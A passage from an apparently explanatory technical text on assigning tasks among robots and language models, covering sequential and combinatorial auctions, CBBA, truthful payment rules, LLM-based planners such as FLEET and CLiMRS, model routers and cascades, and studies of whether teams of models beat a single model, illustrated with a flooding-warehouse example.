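| Ceiling, valve, gas | D ceiling, R valve, S gas | 19 min |
| Valve, gas, ceiling | R valve, D gas | Nobody can do the ceiling |

If P announces the gas first, R wins it and S has to close the valve, which takes 15 minutes. Announcing the valve first and the ceiling second gives the best plan, which takes 19 minutes. If the gas comes second instead, D wins it with a bid of 6 minutes, and the only robot left for the ceiling has no camera. P could announce the tasks with the fewest capable robots first. Here the valve and the ceiling each have two, so this rule puts both before the gas, which allows the two 19-minute orders and excludes the bad ones. The rule won't always work, because it ignores how much the robots differ.

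In each round of a *sequential single-item auction*, robots usually bid on all the remaining tasks and the lowest bid overall wins, so the order isn't fixed in advance. In the warehouse, this gives the same 24-minute plan as the greedy planner. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) reports that when robots have to visit a set of places in known terrain, the auction guarantees a total distance within a constant factor of the minimum. This guarantee doesn't cover the warehouse example, because each robot can take only one task and some robots can't do some tasks.

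The order in which tasks are announced still matters if the robots may do several tasks in a row and bid the time at which they would finish. Announcing the gas first gives R the gas and the valve, and the last task ends after 12 minutes. It ends after 10 minutes if the order is valve, gas, ceiling, and after 8 if the order is valve, ceiling, gas. If the robots instead bid only the extra working time, every order gives R the gas and the valve, because it is fastest at each. The bidding rule therefore has to match what the team wants to minimise.

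### Bidding on bundles

In a *combinatorial auction*, robots bid on sets of tasks, called bundles, and the auctioneer chooses the best combination of compatible bids. R could bid 5 minutes to read the gas and 7 minutes to close the valve, on the condition that it gets only one of these tasks. With similar bids from D and S, the auctioneer can compare every combination and find the 19-minute plan regardless of the order of the tasks.

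Bundles also help when doing tasks together takes less work than doing them separately. If two gas readings are at the end of the same long corridor, a robot that bids on one doesn't know whether it will win the other, so its bid has to allow for making the whole trip for one reading. Bidding on the pair removes that uncertainty because the robot knows that winning means taking both readings.

The drawback of bidding on bundles is the number of bids, because possible bundles multiply with the number of tasks, as possible groups do with the number of robots. Choosing the best combination of bids is also NP-hard, and the auctioneer becomes a central planner again, though one that receives bids instead of the robots' data. Limiting bundles to two or three tasks keeps the auction manageable but misses savings from larger bundles.

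Another option is to form the bundles before the auction. In OATH, a system by Li and colleagues, a central program groups tasks by the length of the route between them, so two tasks on opposite sides of a wall don't count as close. Robots then bid for whole groups, and each selects tasks within the group it wins. This needs far fewer bids, but a bad grouping limits every later plan.

### Agreeing without an auctioneer

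Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer. In their *consensus-based bundle algorithm* (CBBA), each robot builds its own bundle of tasks and compares bids with the robots it can reach. Bids are now scores, so the highest bid wins. Suppose a task is worth 20 points minus the minute at which the robot finishes it, and each robot may take two tasks.

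Each robot builds a bundle of tasks one at a time, each time adding the task that most increases its total score. It considers only tasks on which it can beat the highest bid it knows of, and its bid for each task is the increase in its score.

| Robot | First task and bid | Second task and bid |
|---|---|---|
| D | Ceiling, 16 | Gas, 10 |
| R | Gas, 15 | Valve, 8 |
| S | Gas, 12 | None |

R bids only 8 for the valve because it would read the gas first and finish the valve after 12 minutes. S doesn't add the valve because it would finish after 23 minutes and get a negative score.

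**Exchanging winning bids.** Each robot lists the highest bid it knows of for each task and which robot made it. It sends this list to its neighbours, with timestamps that show how recent the information is. R can relay the lists if D and S are out of each other's range.

**Resolving conflicts.** R has the highest bid for the gas, so D and S drop it. A robot that loses a task must also drop every task it added afterwards, because it based those later bids on doing the lost task. If another robot outbid R for the gas, R would drop the valve too. R could then bid 13 for the valve, since it would finish after 7 minutes.

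The robots repeat these steps until nothing changes. S now considers the valve alone, but its bid of 5 wouldn't beat R's 8. D therefore photographs the ceiling and R does the other two tasks, for a total score of 39. The best plan would give each robot one task and score 41.

CBBA is certain to reach agreement if the scores have *diminishing marginal gain*, meaning that a task never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. The valve meets this condition, since it is worth 13 to R on its own and 8 after the gas. Messages must also be able to reach every robot, directly or through others, and all robots must break ties by the same rule. In a fixed network where robots update together, the number of rounds is at most the number of assigned tasks times the number of links between the two most distant robots. For three tasks, that is at most three rounds if every robot can reach the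 others directly, and six if D and S must communicate through R.

If the scores meet the same condition and the robots calculate them from accurate information, the agreed plan achieves at least half of the best possible total score. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the same figure for problems that maximise a sum of scores. Half is the worst case, and the warehouse plan reaches 95%. The guarantee covers only the score, so it doesn't limit the robots to twice the minimum time.

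Real networks lose messages. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) cites tests of a version of CBBA for robots that update at different times. In those tests, lost messages could leave a task with two robots or none. The original algorithm waits until several rounds pass without a new message. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which applies CBBA to satellites, found that this wait did not leave enough time to schedule the observations.

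### Why a shared pump causes trouble

The 12 kg pump breaks the assumption of diminishing gain. R adds nothing by going to the pump alone, but makes the task possible if S is already there. R's gain also depends on what S does, while CBBA calculates a robot's score from that robot's own bundle. If each rover bids what it could achieve alone, both bid zero and neither moves the pump.

The satellite study faced a milder version of the problem, because other observations in the bundle could make an observation more valuable. It used *bid warping*, which changes the bids before the satellites share them so that they can still reach agreement. A common way to do this is to cap each new bid at the lowest bid already in the bundle. If R had already bid 5 and the next task would add 20, R would still bid 5. The robots can then agree, but R may lose the task to a robot that values it at only 6, so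 the half-of-optimum guarantee no longer holds. Warping doesn't help with the pump, since a cap can't raise a bid of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* uses a different adaptation of CBBA as one of its baselines. Several robots can win the same task until their combined capabilities meet its requirements. R's payload would cover 8 of the 12 kg, and the task would stay open until S joined. This rule allows a coalition but doesn't ensure that both rovers arrive together. If there were two heavy pumps, R could win a place at one and S at the other, and each would wait for a partner. Releasing a waiting robot after a time limit would break the deadlock, but the robots could make the same choice again.

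### Sending fewer messages

Robots that keep exchanging bids when nothing has changed waste battery power and bandwidth. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* describes an earlier version of CBBA that communicated only after certain events, which cut communication by 52% without making the assignments worse.

Aznar and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2026 on a simulated rescue with 20 robots and 100 victims at a time. A robot starts an exchange when it has a new bundle, when its bid has changed a lot, or when it can clearly outbid the current winner. It also does so if too much time has passed. That interval gets longer when the robot loses few tasks to others and shorter when it loses many. These are the totals over 50 runs:

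| Method | Rescues | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after events | 31,800 | 27,853 |
| Exchange at fixed intervals | 32,807 | 81,153 |
| Plain CBBA | 21,756 | 271,415 |
| No communication | 21,725 | 0 |

Exchanging bids after events took 66% fewer messages than exchanging them at fixed intervals, and the 3% difference in rescues was not statistically significant. This comparison is fair because both methods run the same control program on each robot. Plain CBBA looks much worse, but it ran on a different control program, so its result doesn't show the effect of the messages alone. With 500 victims at a time, plain CBBA rescued 23% more than the event-based method, though it sent over 30 times as many messages.

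This system handles capabilities less convincingly. Its formal rules ban a robot from a task that needs a different capability, but its bidding formula only cuts such a robot's bid to a tenth. A robot with the wrong capability 2 m away would bid 0.05 and beat a suitable one 25 m away, which would bid 0.04. In the runs with events, robots made 23,091 rescue attempts that failed because their capability didn't match, compared with 31,800 successful rescues. The robots had the capability information when they bid, so it would be better if unsuitable ones didn't bid at all.

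### Lending robots to another team

Teams can also exchange robots. Karam and colleagues base their rule for this on Hamilton's rule from biology, which describes when it pays for an animal to help a relative at its own expense. Team i lends a robot to team j only if

wⱼBⱼ > wᵢCᵢ

where B is the receiving team's gain, C is the lending team's loss, and the weights w are the importance of the two missions.

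Suppose a team in the next building could finish 5 minutes sooner with S. If the warehouse team doesn't have to move the pump, lending S would delay it by 2 minutes, because its last task would end after 10 minutes instead of 8. If both missions are equally important, S should go. If the warehouse mission is three times as important, the weighted loss is 6, which exceeds the gain of 5, so S should stay. If the warehouse team still has to move the pump, losing S makes that task impossible, so S is worth much more to the team.

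Checking each robot separately can also fail. The warehouse can manage without S, or without R if S closes the valve, but if both leave at once, nobody can close it. To reduce this risk, the neural network that Karam and colleagues trained for mixed teams accounts for the other robots' likely moves.

On test problems, the network assigned 90.4% of robots to the same team as an exact optimiser did, but leaving every robot in place would have matched the optimiser for 82.3%. Among the robots that should have moved, the network assigned 67.2% to the right destination. Its main advantage is speed. It needed under 3 seconds per decision for 150 robots in 50 teams, while exact search failed to finish within an hour for 21 robots in seven teams.

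In the physical fire-fighting trials, how much lending helped depended heavily on where the robots started. The fixed teams failed three trials, but they couldn't have succeeded in those because one region had no fire-fighting robot. In the other two trials, lending took longer than using fixed teams (36.3 seconds against 36.0, and 52.6 against 44.9) because the robots had to travel.

### When bids are wrong

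All of these methods assume that bids are accurate. A single owner of all the robots usually has no reason to inflate their bids, but separate owners do. Suppose each minute of work costs an owner €1 and the winner receives the amount it bid. The gas reading would cost R's owner €5 and D's owner €6. If R's owner knows this, it can bid €5.90 and keep the extra €0.90. If it overestimates D's bid, it may bid too high and lose the job even though R is the cheapest robot.

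A *second-price auction* removes this incentive. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. R bids €5 and receives €6. Bidding €5.90 wouldn't increase R's payment, and bidding €7 would lose R the job. Bidding below the true cost doesn't help either. If D bid €4 to take the job from R, it would receive €5 for work that costs it €6.

This works only when there is a single task. If each robot can take one task and the gas is auctioned before the valve, R's owner does better by deliberately losing the gas. R would make a profit of €1 on the gas but €8 on the valve, where S's bid of €15 would set R's payment. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule solves this by auctioning all the tasks together. It pays each winner the lowest total cost of doing all the tasks without that robot, minus the cost of the other robots' work in the chosen plan.

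Suppose robots may take several tasks. The cheapest plan then costs €16 and assigns the ceiling to D and the other two tasks to R. Without R, the three tasks would cost €25. D's work costs €4, so R receives the remaining €21. Without D, the tasks would cost €21. R's work costs €12, so D receives €9. No owner can gain by lying alone, though owners can still gain by colluding, and the buyer pays €30 for work that costs €16. The rule also requires finding the cheapest plan. Using the same payments with an approximate method such as CBBA can make lying profitable again.

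A truthful auction gets bidders to reveal their actual estimates, but no payment rule can correct an honest mistake in them. If S's software estimates 5 minutes for the valve instead of 15, S bids €5 and beats R's €7. The valve closes 8 minutes later than it would have with R, and S's owner receives €7 for work that costs €15. A penalty for late work would make the owner more careful next time, but the software can't allow for an error it hasn't detected.

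Auctions tend to select bids with such errors. Suppose ten robots would each take 10 minutes to do a task, and their estimates vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The lowest bid will be about 7 minutes on average, so the winner will usually be late even though the estimates are right on average. This error grows with the number of bidders.

The manager can use past results to correct the bids, as with overconfident predictions of success. If S's valve jobs have usually taken three times as long as it bid, P can treat S's bid of 5 minutes as 15 and choose R. But if payments depend on the corrected bids, an owner who learns of the correction may bid lower to offset it.

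## Assign work with and among language models

A solver or an auction needs tasks, times and capabilities in a fixed format, but a person in a flooding warehouse is more likely to shout "photograph the ceiling, check for gas and close valve 3, fast". A language model can turn that instruction into tasks and propose a robot for each one.

Language models can also be the workers, in which case someone has to decide which model gets which question. Unlike a drone without an arm, which can't close a valve, almost any model will attempt almost any question, so the choice depends mostly on price and reliability.

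### One prompt or a negotiation

In direct prompting, one language model gets the instruction, the robots' descriptions and the current situation, and writes the plan. SMART-LLM, a planner from 2023, works this way. This approach takes little effort to set up, but no other program checks the plan before the robots act on it.

Another approach gives each robot its own model. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, present CLiMRS, which repeats a cycle:

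1. A general planner splits the job into subtasks and the robots into groups.
2. A manager model in each group chooses a command for each of its robots.
3. Each robot's own model checks whether the robot can carry out the command. If it can't, the robot stays idle for that cycle and reports why.
4. The planner and the managers get these reports, the new observations and the last five turns of dialogue, and the cycle starts again.

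The paper calls this negotiation, but it works more like a chain of command in which robots can refuse orders.

Song and colleagues tested it in a physics simulator where actions could fail. One robot arm, three wheeled carriers and a humanoid had to find parts in several rooms and assemble them. The researchers ran each of four versions of the task five times. A run succeeded only if it took at most twice as many steps as a solution they had worked out by hand.

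| Method | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model with everything in its prompt | 0% | 17.0 |
| Robots discuss, and the last one decides | 0% | 17.0 |
| COHERENT (central planner with feedback) | 70% | 15.8 |
| CLiMRS | 100% | 8.8 |
| CLiMRS without groups | 65% | 15.5 |
| CLiMRS without feedback | 20% | 16.8 |
| CLiMRS without dialogue history | 0% | 17.0 |
| Solution by hand | | 8.0 |

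Without groups, CLiMRS did about as well as COHERENT, so its lead seems to come mainly from letting small groups work in parallel. Despite its zeros elsewhere, direct prompting succeeded 62.5% of the time on an easier test with at most three robots and no failed actions, while COHERENT and CLiMRS both reached 97.5%. The researchers counted steps instead of minutes and assumed the models' thinking time was negligible. CLiMRS calls several models in every cycle, so its advantage in minutes could be smaller.

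### FLEET step by step

Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, let the language model describe the problem and leave the assignment to a solver. In the warehouse, it would work like this:

1. **Task list.** The model reads the instruction and a short profile of each robot. It writes a list of tasks, each with a duration and any tasks that must come first. Suppose it estimates 4 minutes for the ceiling, 6 for the gas and 7 for the valve.
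2. **Fitness matrix.** In a second prompt, the model scores how well each robot suits each task. The program then rescales the scores for each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. **Feasibility.** A separate yes-or-no table, based on the robots' listed capabilities, rules out impossible pairs.
4. **Schedule.** An integer program assigns each task to one robot and sets the start times. It respects the required order and never gives a robot two tasks at once. The solver stops after 120 seconds or when the plan is within 1% of the best possible. If it has no plan by then, an auction assigns the tasks.
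5. **Execution.** Each robot has a model that can call only a small set of tested tools. A long delay, a new obstacle or a contradiction between sensors triggers a new plan, and the language model rescores only the affected tasks.

The schedule minimises

αC_max + βΣCᵢ + λΣcᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where C_max is the time at which the last task ends, Cᵢ is the time at which robot i finishes, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if robot i gets task j. The cost cᵢⱼ is 1/(1 + γfᵢⱼ) plus an optional travel cost, so a higher fitness fᵢⱼ makes a pair cheaper. The weights α, β, λ and γ are settings, and finishing early has priority.

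This formula can choose a bad plan even if the model's scores are sensible. Suppose the model gives these scores, with the rescaled value after each arrow:

| Task | D | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.9 → 1 | 0.6 → 0.67 | 0 → 0 |
| Gas | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 1 | 0.7 → 0 |
| Valve | 0 → 0 | 0.9 → 1 | 0.4 → 0.44 |

In the solver's model, each task takes the same time whichever robot does it, so every plan with one task per robot ends after 7 minutes and the fitness costs determine the choice. With γ = 1 and no travel cost, the best plan (D ceiling, S gas, R valve) costs 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.00. Swapping the two rovers lowers the cost to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.69, so the solver assigns S to the valve. S takes 15 minutes there, and the last task ends 7 minutes later than under the best plan.

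Rescaling caused part of the problem by turning S's fairly good score of 0.7 for the gas into a 0. The larger problem is that the solver had no information about how slowly S closes valves. If a team has measured how long its robots take on particular tasks, it should give those times to the solver directly and use the model's scores only where it has no measurements.

Rivera and colleagues tested FLEET on PARTNR, a set of simulated household jobs with instructions in ordinary language. The figures are success rates for two-agent teams, averaged over two language models.

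| Method | Any order | Different abilities | Fixed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEET | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| SMART-LLM | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FLEET with an auction instead of the solver | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FLEET without fitness scores | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| PARTNR's decentralised planner | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

FLEET leads SMART-LLM by only 0.02 on average and is slightly behind on tasks with a fixed order, where a solver should help most. The comparisons between versions of FLEET are more informative. Adding the solver to the basic system raised success on fixed-order tasks from 0.26 to 0.49. Adding fitness scores raised success on tasks that need different abilities from 0.27 to 0.67. The scores may help this much partly because they also indicate what each robot can do, which a complete feasibility table would show more reliably.

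The researchers also ran FLEET on two walking robots, one with a thermal camera and one with an ordinary camera. Each robot inspected the same two objects, with only one robot at an object at a time. The two demonstrations show that FLEET can run on real robots, but they are too few to establish a success rate.

FLEET and CLiMRS were evaluated on different tests, so their success rates don't show which is better. FLEET seems better suited to jobs with known tasks and deadlines, and CLiMRS to jobs where the robots discover what to do as they go.

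### Faults in the plans

A language model may assign a robot an action it can't perform, such as having D push the valve handle. Song and colleagues saw both single robots and whole groups get subtasks they couldn't do. The best protection is to make the model choose from a fixed list of actions and have ordinary code reject anything else. *LLM-HBT* uses a library that lists each action with the conditions it needs. If the model finds no suitable action, the program reports that the team can't complete the task.

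Models also omit constraints. If an operator adds "don't touch the valve until we know the gas level" and the model leaves this out of the task list, the solver may schedule the gas check and the valve task both for minute 0. The schedule would be optimal for the problem the solver received, which makes the mistake easy to overlook. Some rules don't fit the solver's format. FLEET's published equations stop one robot from doing two tasks at once, but they don't stop two robots from meeting at one object, so the model has to prevent that by ordering the tasks. Whoever approves the plan should therefore compare the list of constraints, not just the schedule, with the original instruction.

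Some instructions are too vague to plan from. In He, Wei and colleagues' *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026), a planner given a command like "tidy up" can request a closer look from a robot before finishing the task list. This seems safer than planning from a guess about which objects are out of place.

Researchers often expect a central model to get worse as the team grows, because its prompt has to hold more information. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, tested this against a system with one model per robot. The robots describe themselves, propose plans and elect a leader whose plan guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions. These are the success rates when the task didn't change during the run:

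| Types of robot | Central planner (COHERENT) | GPT-4o on each robot | Small trained model on each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| 3 | 53% | 80% | 78% |
| 4 | 56% | 86% | 96% |

The central planner did worse with three or four types than with two, but it didn't decline steadily. The teams were small and differed in more than size, since some had a drone and others didn't. So the test supports using one model per robot on these tasks, but it doesn't show how either method would perform with 40 robots. The amount of reading still grows with separate models, because each robot's model starts by reading every robot's description, so 4 robots need 16 readings and 40 need 1,600.

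Yu and colleagues trained the small model, which had 4 billion parameters, on 30,390 examples from their benchmark. It matched or beat GPT-4o with two or four types of robot and fell slightly behind with three. For a company that repeats similar jobs, training a small model could be cheaper than paying for a large one, though the small model may do worse on unfamiliar work.

### Route a question to a model

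A *router* predicts how well each available model would answer a question and what the answer would cost, and then picks a model. If model m costs cₘ and is right with probability pₘ, and a wrong answer costs L, the router picks the model with the lowest

cₘ + (1 − pₘ)L.

Suppose V, the warehouse's vision model, could be a small model at €0.002 per photo or a large one at €0.02. A wrong reading costs €1, because someone has to walk over and check the label.

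| Photo | Small model | Large model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 99% right, €0.012 expected cost | 99.5% right, €0.025 | Small |
| Blurred | 70% right, €0.302 | 95% right, €0.07 | Large |

Using the large model for the sharp photo costs 1.8 cents more but reduces the expected cost of errors by only half a cent. For the blurred photo, it reduces that expected cost by 25 cents at the same extra price.

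A *cascade* calls the small model first and sends the photo to the large one only if the small model's confidence is low, so it doesn't have to predict which photos are difficult. Suppose 800 of 1,000 photos are sharp and 200 are blurred, so the small model gets 68 wrong. The confidence check sends the large model 54 of these, along with 93 photos the small model read correctly. The large model gets 15 of these 147 photos wrong.

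| Method | Model calls | Wrong readings | Total at €1 per error | Total at €0.10 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | €2.00 | 68 | €70.00 | €8.80 |
| Always large | €20.00 | 14 | €34.00 | €21.40 |
| Cascade | €4.94 | 29 | €33.94 | €7.84 |
| Perfect router | €5.60 | 18 | €23.60 | €7.40 |

At €1 per error, the cascade saves about €15 on calls compared with always using the large model, but its 15 extra wrong readings cancel the saving. At 10 cents per error, the cascade is much cheaper. If an error costs more than €3.60, even the perfect router costs more than always using the large model. Closing the sprinkler valve by mistake could cost thousands of euros, so saving two cents on reading its label makes no sense.

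The router in the table always recognises a blurred photo, which a real one wouldn't. At €1 per error, always using the large model would be cheaper if the router sent more than about 22% of the blurred photos to the small one. So a router needs testing on the kind of work it will handle. A team can run both models on a few hundred old photos, record which answers were right and train the router on the results. It should repeat this whenever a model or its price changes.

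A cascade depends just as heavily on its confidence check, because a confidently wrong reading never reaches the large model. The small model's own estimate is a weak check, since language models tend to be overconfident, as the tests of self-predictions showed. An alternative is to ask the small model three times and escalate if the answers differ. This would cost €0.006 per photo instead of €0.002, and it wouldn't catch an error that the model makes every time. Escalation also takes longer because the two models work one after the other, which could matter if a robot is waiting at the valve.

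### Orchestrators that learn whom to call

A router makes one choice per question, while an orchestrator like P has to pick a model for each subtask and decide when to stop. The best choice can depend on earlier results. For example, if a cheap model has failed at a subtask, it may be better to try a stronger model than to ask the same one again.

Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to assign work. The orchestrator tries different sequences of calls and gets a reward at the end of each, such as 1 for a successful job or 0 for a failed one, minus λ for each euro spent. Training makes the sequences with higher rewards more likely.

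Suppose using a strong model for everything succeeds 90% of the time and costs €2 per job, while using it only for the final check succeeds 88% of the time and costs €0.80. If λ is 0.1, the average rewards are 0.70 and 0.80, so the orchestrator learns to use the strong model only for the final check. If λ is 0.01, the rewards are 0.88 and 0.872, so it learns to use the strong model for everything. Whoever sets λ should base it on what a failed job costs.

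The reward comes only at the end of a run, so the orchestrator needs many runs to learn which call affected the result. It also learns to use a particular set of models, so its choices may no longer be suitable after someone replaces one of them.

It isn't clear which role should get the strongest model. In *Dr. MAS*, a team lost almost no performance on search tasks when only its verifier used the larger model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite on a web-browsing test. Teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, and this held for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

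Both results may be right. A verifier that rejects bad answers can make up for weak workers if the workers can try again, but an orchestrator can't use a fact that no worker found. Each result comes from a single kind of task, so testing both arrangements would be sensible before buying a large model for either role.

### Does a team beat one model?

A team of models makes more calls than a single model, and extra calls can help without any teamwork. If a model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer, accuracy often rises. A fair test should therefore compare the team with a single model that gets a similar number of calls.

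Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine published studies to see whether teams still beat a single model that can answer repeatedly. The studies included 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and repeated sampling was also tested. In 53 of these, the team's lead disappeared with repeated sampling. Across the studies, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget.

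One of the nine, a 2025 study of debate by Choi and colleagues, compared three methods over 14 pairs of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation than the debate, because it used only the answers that the agents gave before they started debating.

The cost of a debate grows quickly because each agent has to read the others' messages. For K agents and T rounds, *PACE* gives the number of single answers that would use as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write):

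k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. If the answer is as long as the prompt, r is 0.5, and a debate between five agents over two rounds costs as much as 20 single answers.

*PACE* also proves when discussion can add information. If every agent has the same evidence, their messages can't contain further evidence about the answer. Discussion may still help by giving the models more time to think, but so can repeated sampling. If D can see where a pipe runs and R can read the label on its valve, a message can give one agent information that only the other had. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

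These tests mostly use questions with short answers. Kim and colleagues studied longer tasks, where agents use tools and react to the results. They compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, keeping the average number of reasoning tokens equal.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
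| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis splits well between agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting splits badly, and a single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and make the object by itself. Although the recipe and the inventory were visible at once, the team gave them to different agents and used up its budget on messages. The table favours teams slightly, because it shows the best of four team designs for each task.

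The budgets weren't fully equal either, since the single agent took about 7 turns per task and the teams took between 11 and 44. More turns usually mean more text to reread, so the teams probably cost more even when they did no better.

Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a team helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts if it succeeds more often. Their results include exceptions, such as the office tasks, and the statistical term behind the threshold is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. If the rule holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve.

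Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service in about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all using the same model, and limited the tokens the team could write. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. In two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and then it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

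However, the orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, so about three quarters of its orders to change the database didn't go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but didn't rerun the full test with it. Their result is therefore strong evidence against this team, but weaker evidence against teams in customer service generally.

### Do mixed teams beat copies of the best model?

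Whether to mix different models is a separate question from whether to use a team. Mixing can help because different models make different mistakes, but it can hurt because adding weaker models lowers the average quality of the answers.

The best-known dispute concerns *Mixture-of-Agents* (MoA), a 2024 method in which several models answer a question and another model combines their answers. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the different models with repeated answers from the best one and called this *Self-MoA*. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions, combining answers from six different models scored 59.1, while combining six answers from the strongest of them scored 65.7. That model scored 53.1 alone, so both methods improved on it, but combining its own answers helped more than mixing models.

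They then tried three models with different strengths:

| Test | Best model alone | Best of 13 mixes | Self-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning about code | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Self-MoA beat every mix, but a single answer from the mathematics model scored higher than either method. Combining that model's answers through a general model lowered the score, which suggests that the combining model was the weak point. When Li and colleagues also used the best model for each test to combine the answers, the mathematics score rose to 69.8%. That is only 0.2 points more than a single answer, and it takes four calls instead of one (three to generate answers and one to combine them).

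Self-MoA also had an advantage because the researchers knew which model was best at each test and used it. In practice, a router would have to identify that model. When the researchers combined the three tests into one and used the same models for every question, two of the mixes beat Self-MoA, though only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. So mixing may be a reasonable choice if nobody can tell in advance which model suits a question.

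How the final answer is chosen also matters. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that mixed teams did much better than uniform ones when a judge picked the best answer, but had no advantage under majority vote. To see why, suppose three copies of one model are each right 80% of the time, and at least one is right on 84% of questions. Suppose also that three different models are right only 72% of the time on average, but at least one is right on 94% of questions. A judge that picks at random gets 80% from the copies and 72% from the mix, while a perfect judge gets 84% and 94%. If accuracy rises evenly between these extremes, the mix becomes better once the judge is about 44% of the way from random to perfect.

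A judge can be very good when a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code. An essay is harder to judge, and so is a valve label that only one camera has seen.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* is more favourable to mixing models and reports gains with both voting and debate. It gave the teams the same number of calls, but calls to different models can have very different prices. To measure how much each kind of variety added, it compared the mixes with the average of three uniform teams, and a mix can beat that average but still do worse than copies of the best model.

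In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of mixing different small models. They had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, then held a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. The vote was right 89.4% of the time and the debate 88.4%. Accuracy depended on how good the members were, not on how different they were. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model, but this wasn't enough for debate to beat the vote.

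Giving copies of one model different personas didn't help either. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the tests, and very different personas recovered only part of the loss. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model could read. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind sampling to level with it, so the same problem, if unnoticed, could explain some of the poor results for debate elsewhere.

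Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on their web-browsing test. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Those that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

### Which arrangement to try first

The studies kept different things equal, so their results don't form a single ranking.

| Task | What did best | What the study kept equal |
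|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Team with an orchestrator (Kim and colleagues) | Reasoning tokens |
| Crafting in a fixed order | Single agent (Kim and colleagues) | Reasoning tokens |
| Customer service | Single agent (Yang and Shi) | Limit on written tokens |
| Following general instructions | Combined answers from the best model (Li and colleagues) | Number of answers |
| Commonsense questions, small models | Vote among independent answers (Ferreira and colleagues) | Number of answers |
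| Several benchmarks, by vote or debate | Mixed team (*Understanding Agent Scaling*) | Number of calls |

None of these tests gave each arrangement the same budget. Yang and Shi cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) that at least measured cost. Automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as a vote among five answers from one model, and mostly did worse. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems.

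It makes sense to start with the best single model, and to let it answer several times if a wrong answer would have serious consequences. A team is worth testing when the work splits into independent parts, or when agents have access to different information. Mixing models is most promising when a reliable check can identify the right answer, or when a cheaper model does nearly as well in one of the roles.

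Mixing models can also make checking more effective, because a copy of a model may repeat its mistakes. Suppose V misreads 10% of labels. If C used the same model and missed 80% of these errors, 8% of all readings would still be wrong after the check. A different model that missed 30% of them would leave 3% wrong, even if it was no better than V at reading labels overall. The warehouse operator could test both models on old photos and count how often they make the same mistake.

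## Hand over the work, record it and reassign it

Once P has chosen R for the valve, it has to send more than the words "close valve 3". R also needs to know what it may do, when to stop, how someone will check the result and whom to tell if something goes wrong. A full handover could look like this:

| Part | For the valve |
|---|---|
| Task | Close valve 3, which feeds the burst pipe |
| Evidence | The photograph of the label and two separate readings of it |
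| Authority | R may turn valve 3. It may not turn other valves or pass the task on |
| Limits | Stop after 15 minutes, or at once if the gas sensor raises an alarm |
| Test of completion | A flow meter shows no water flowing through valve 3 |
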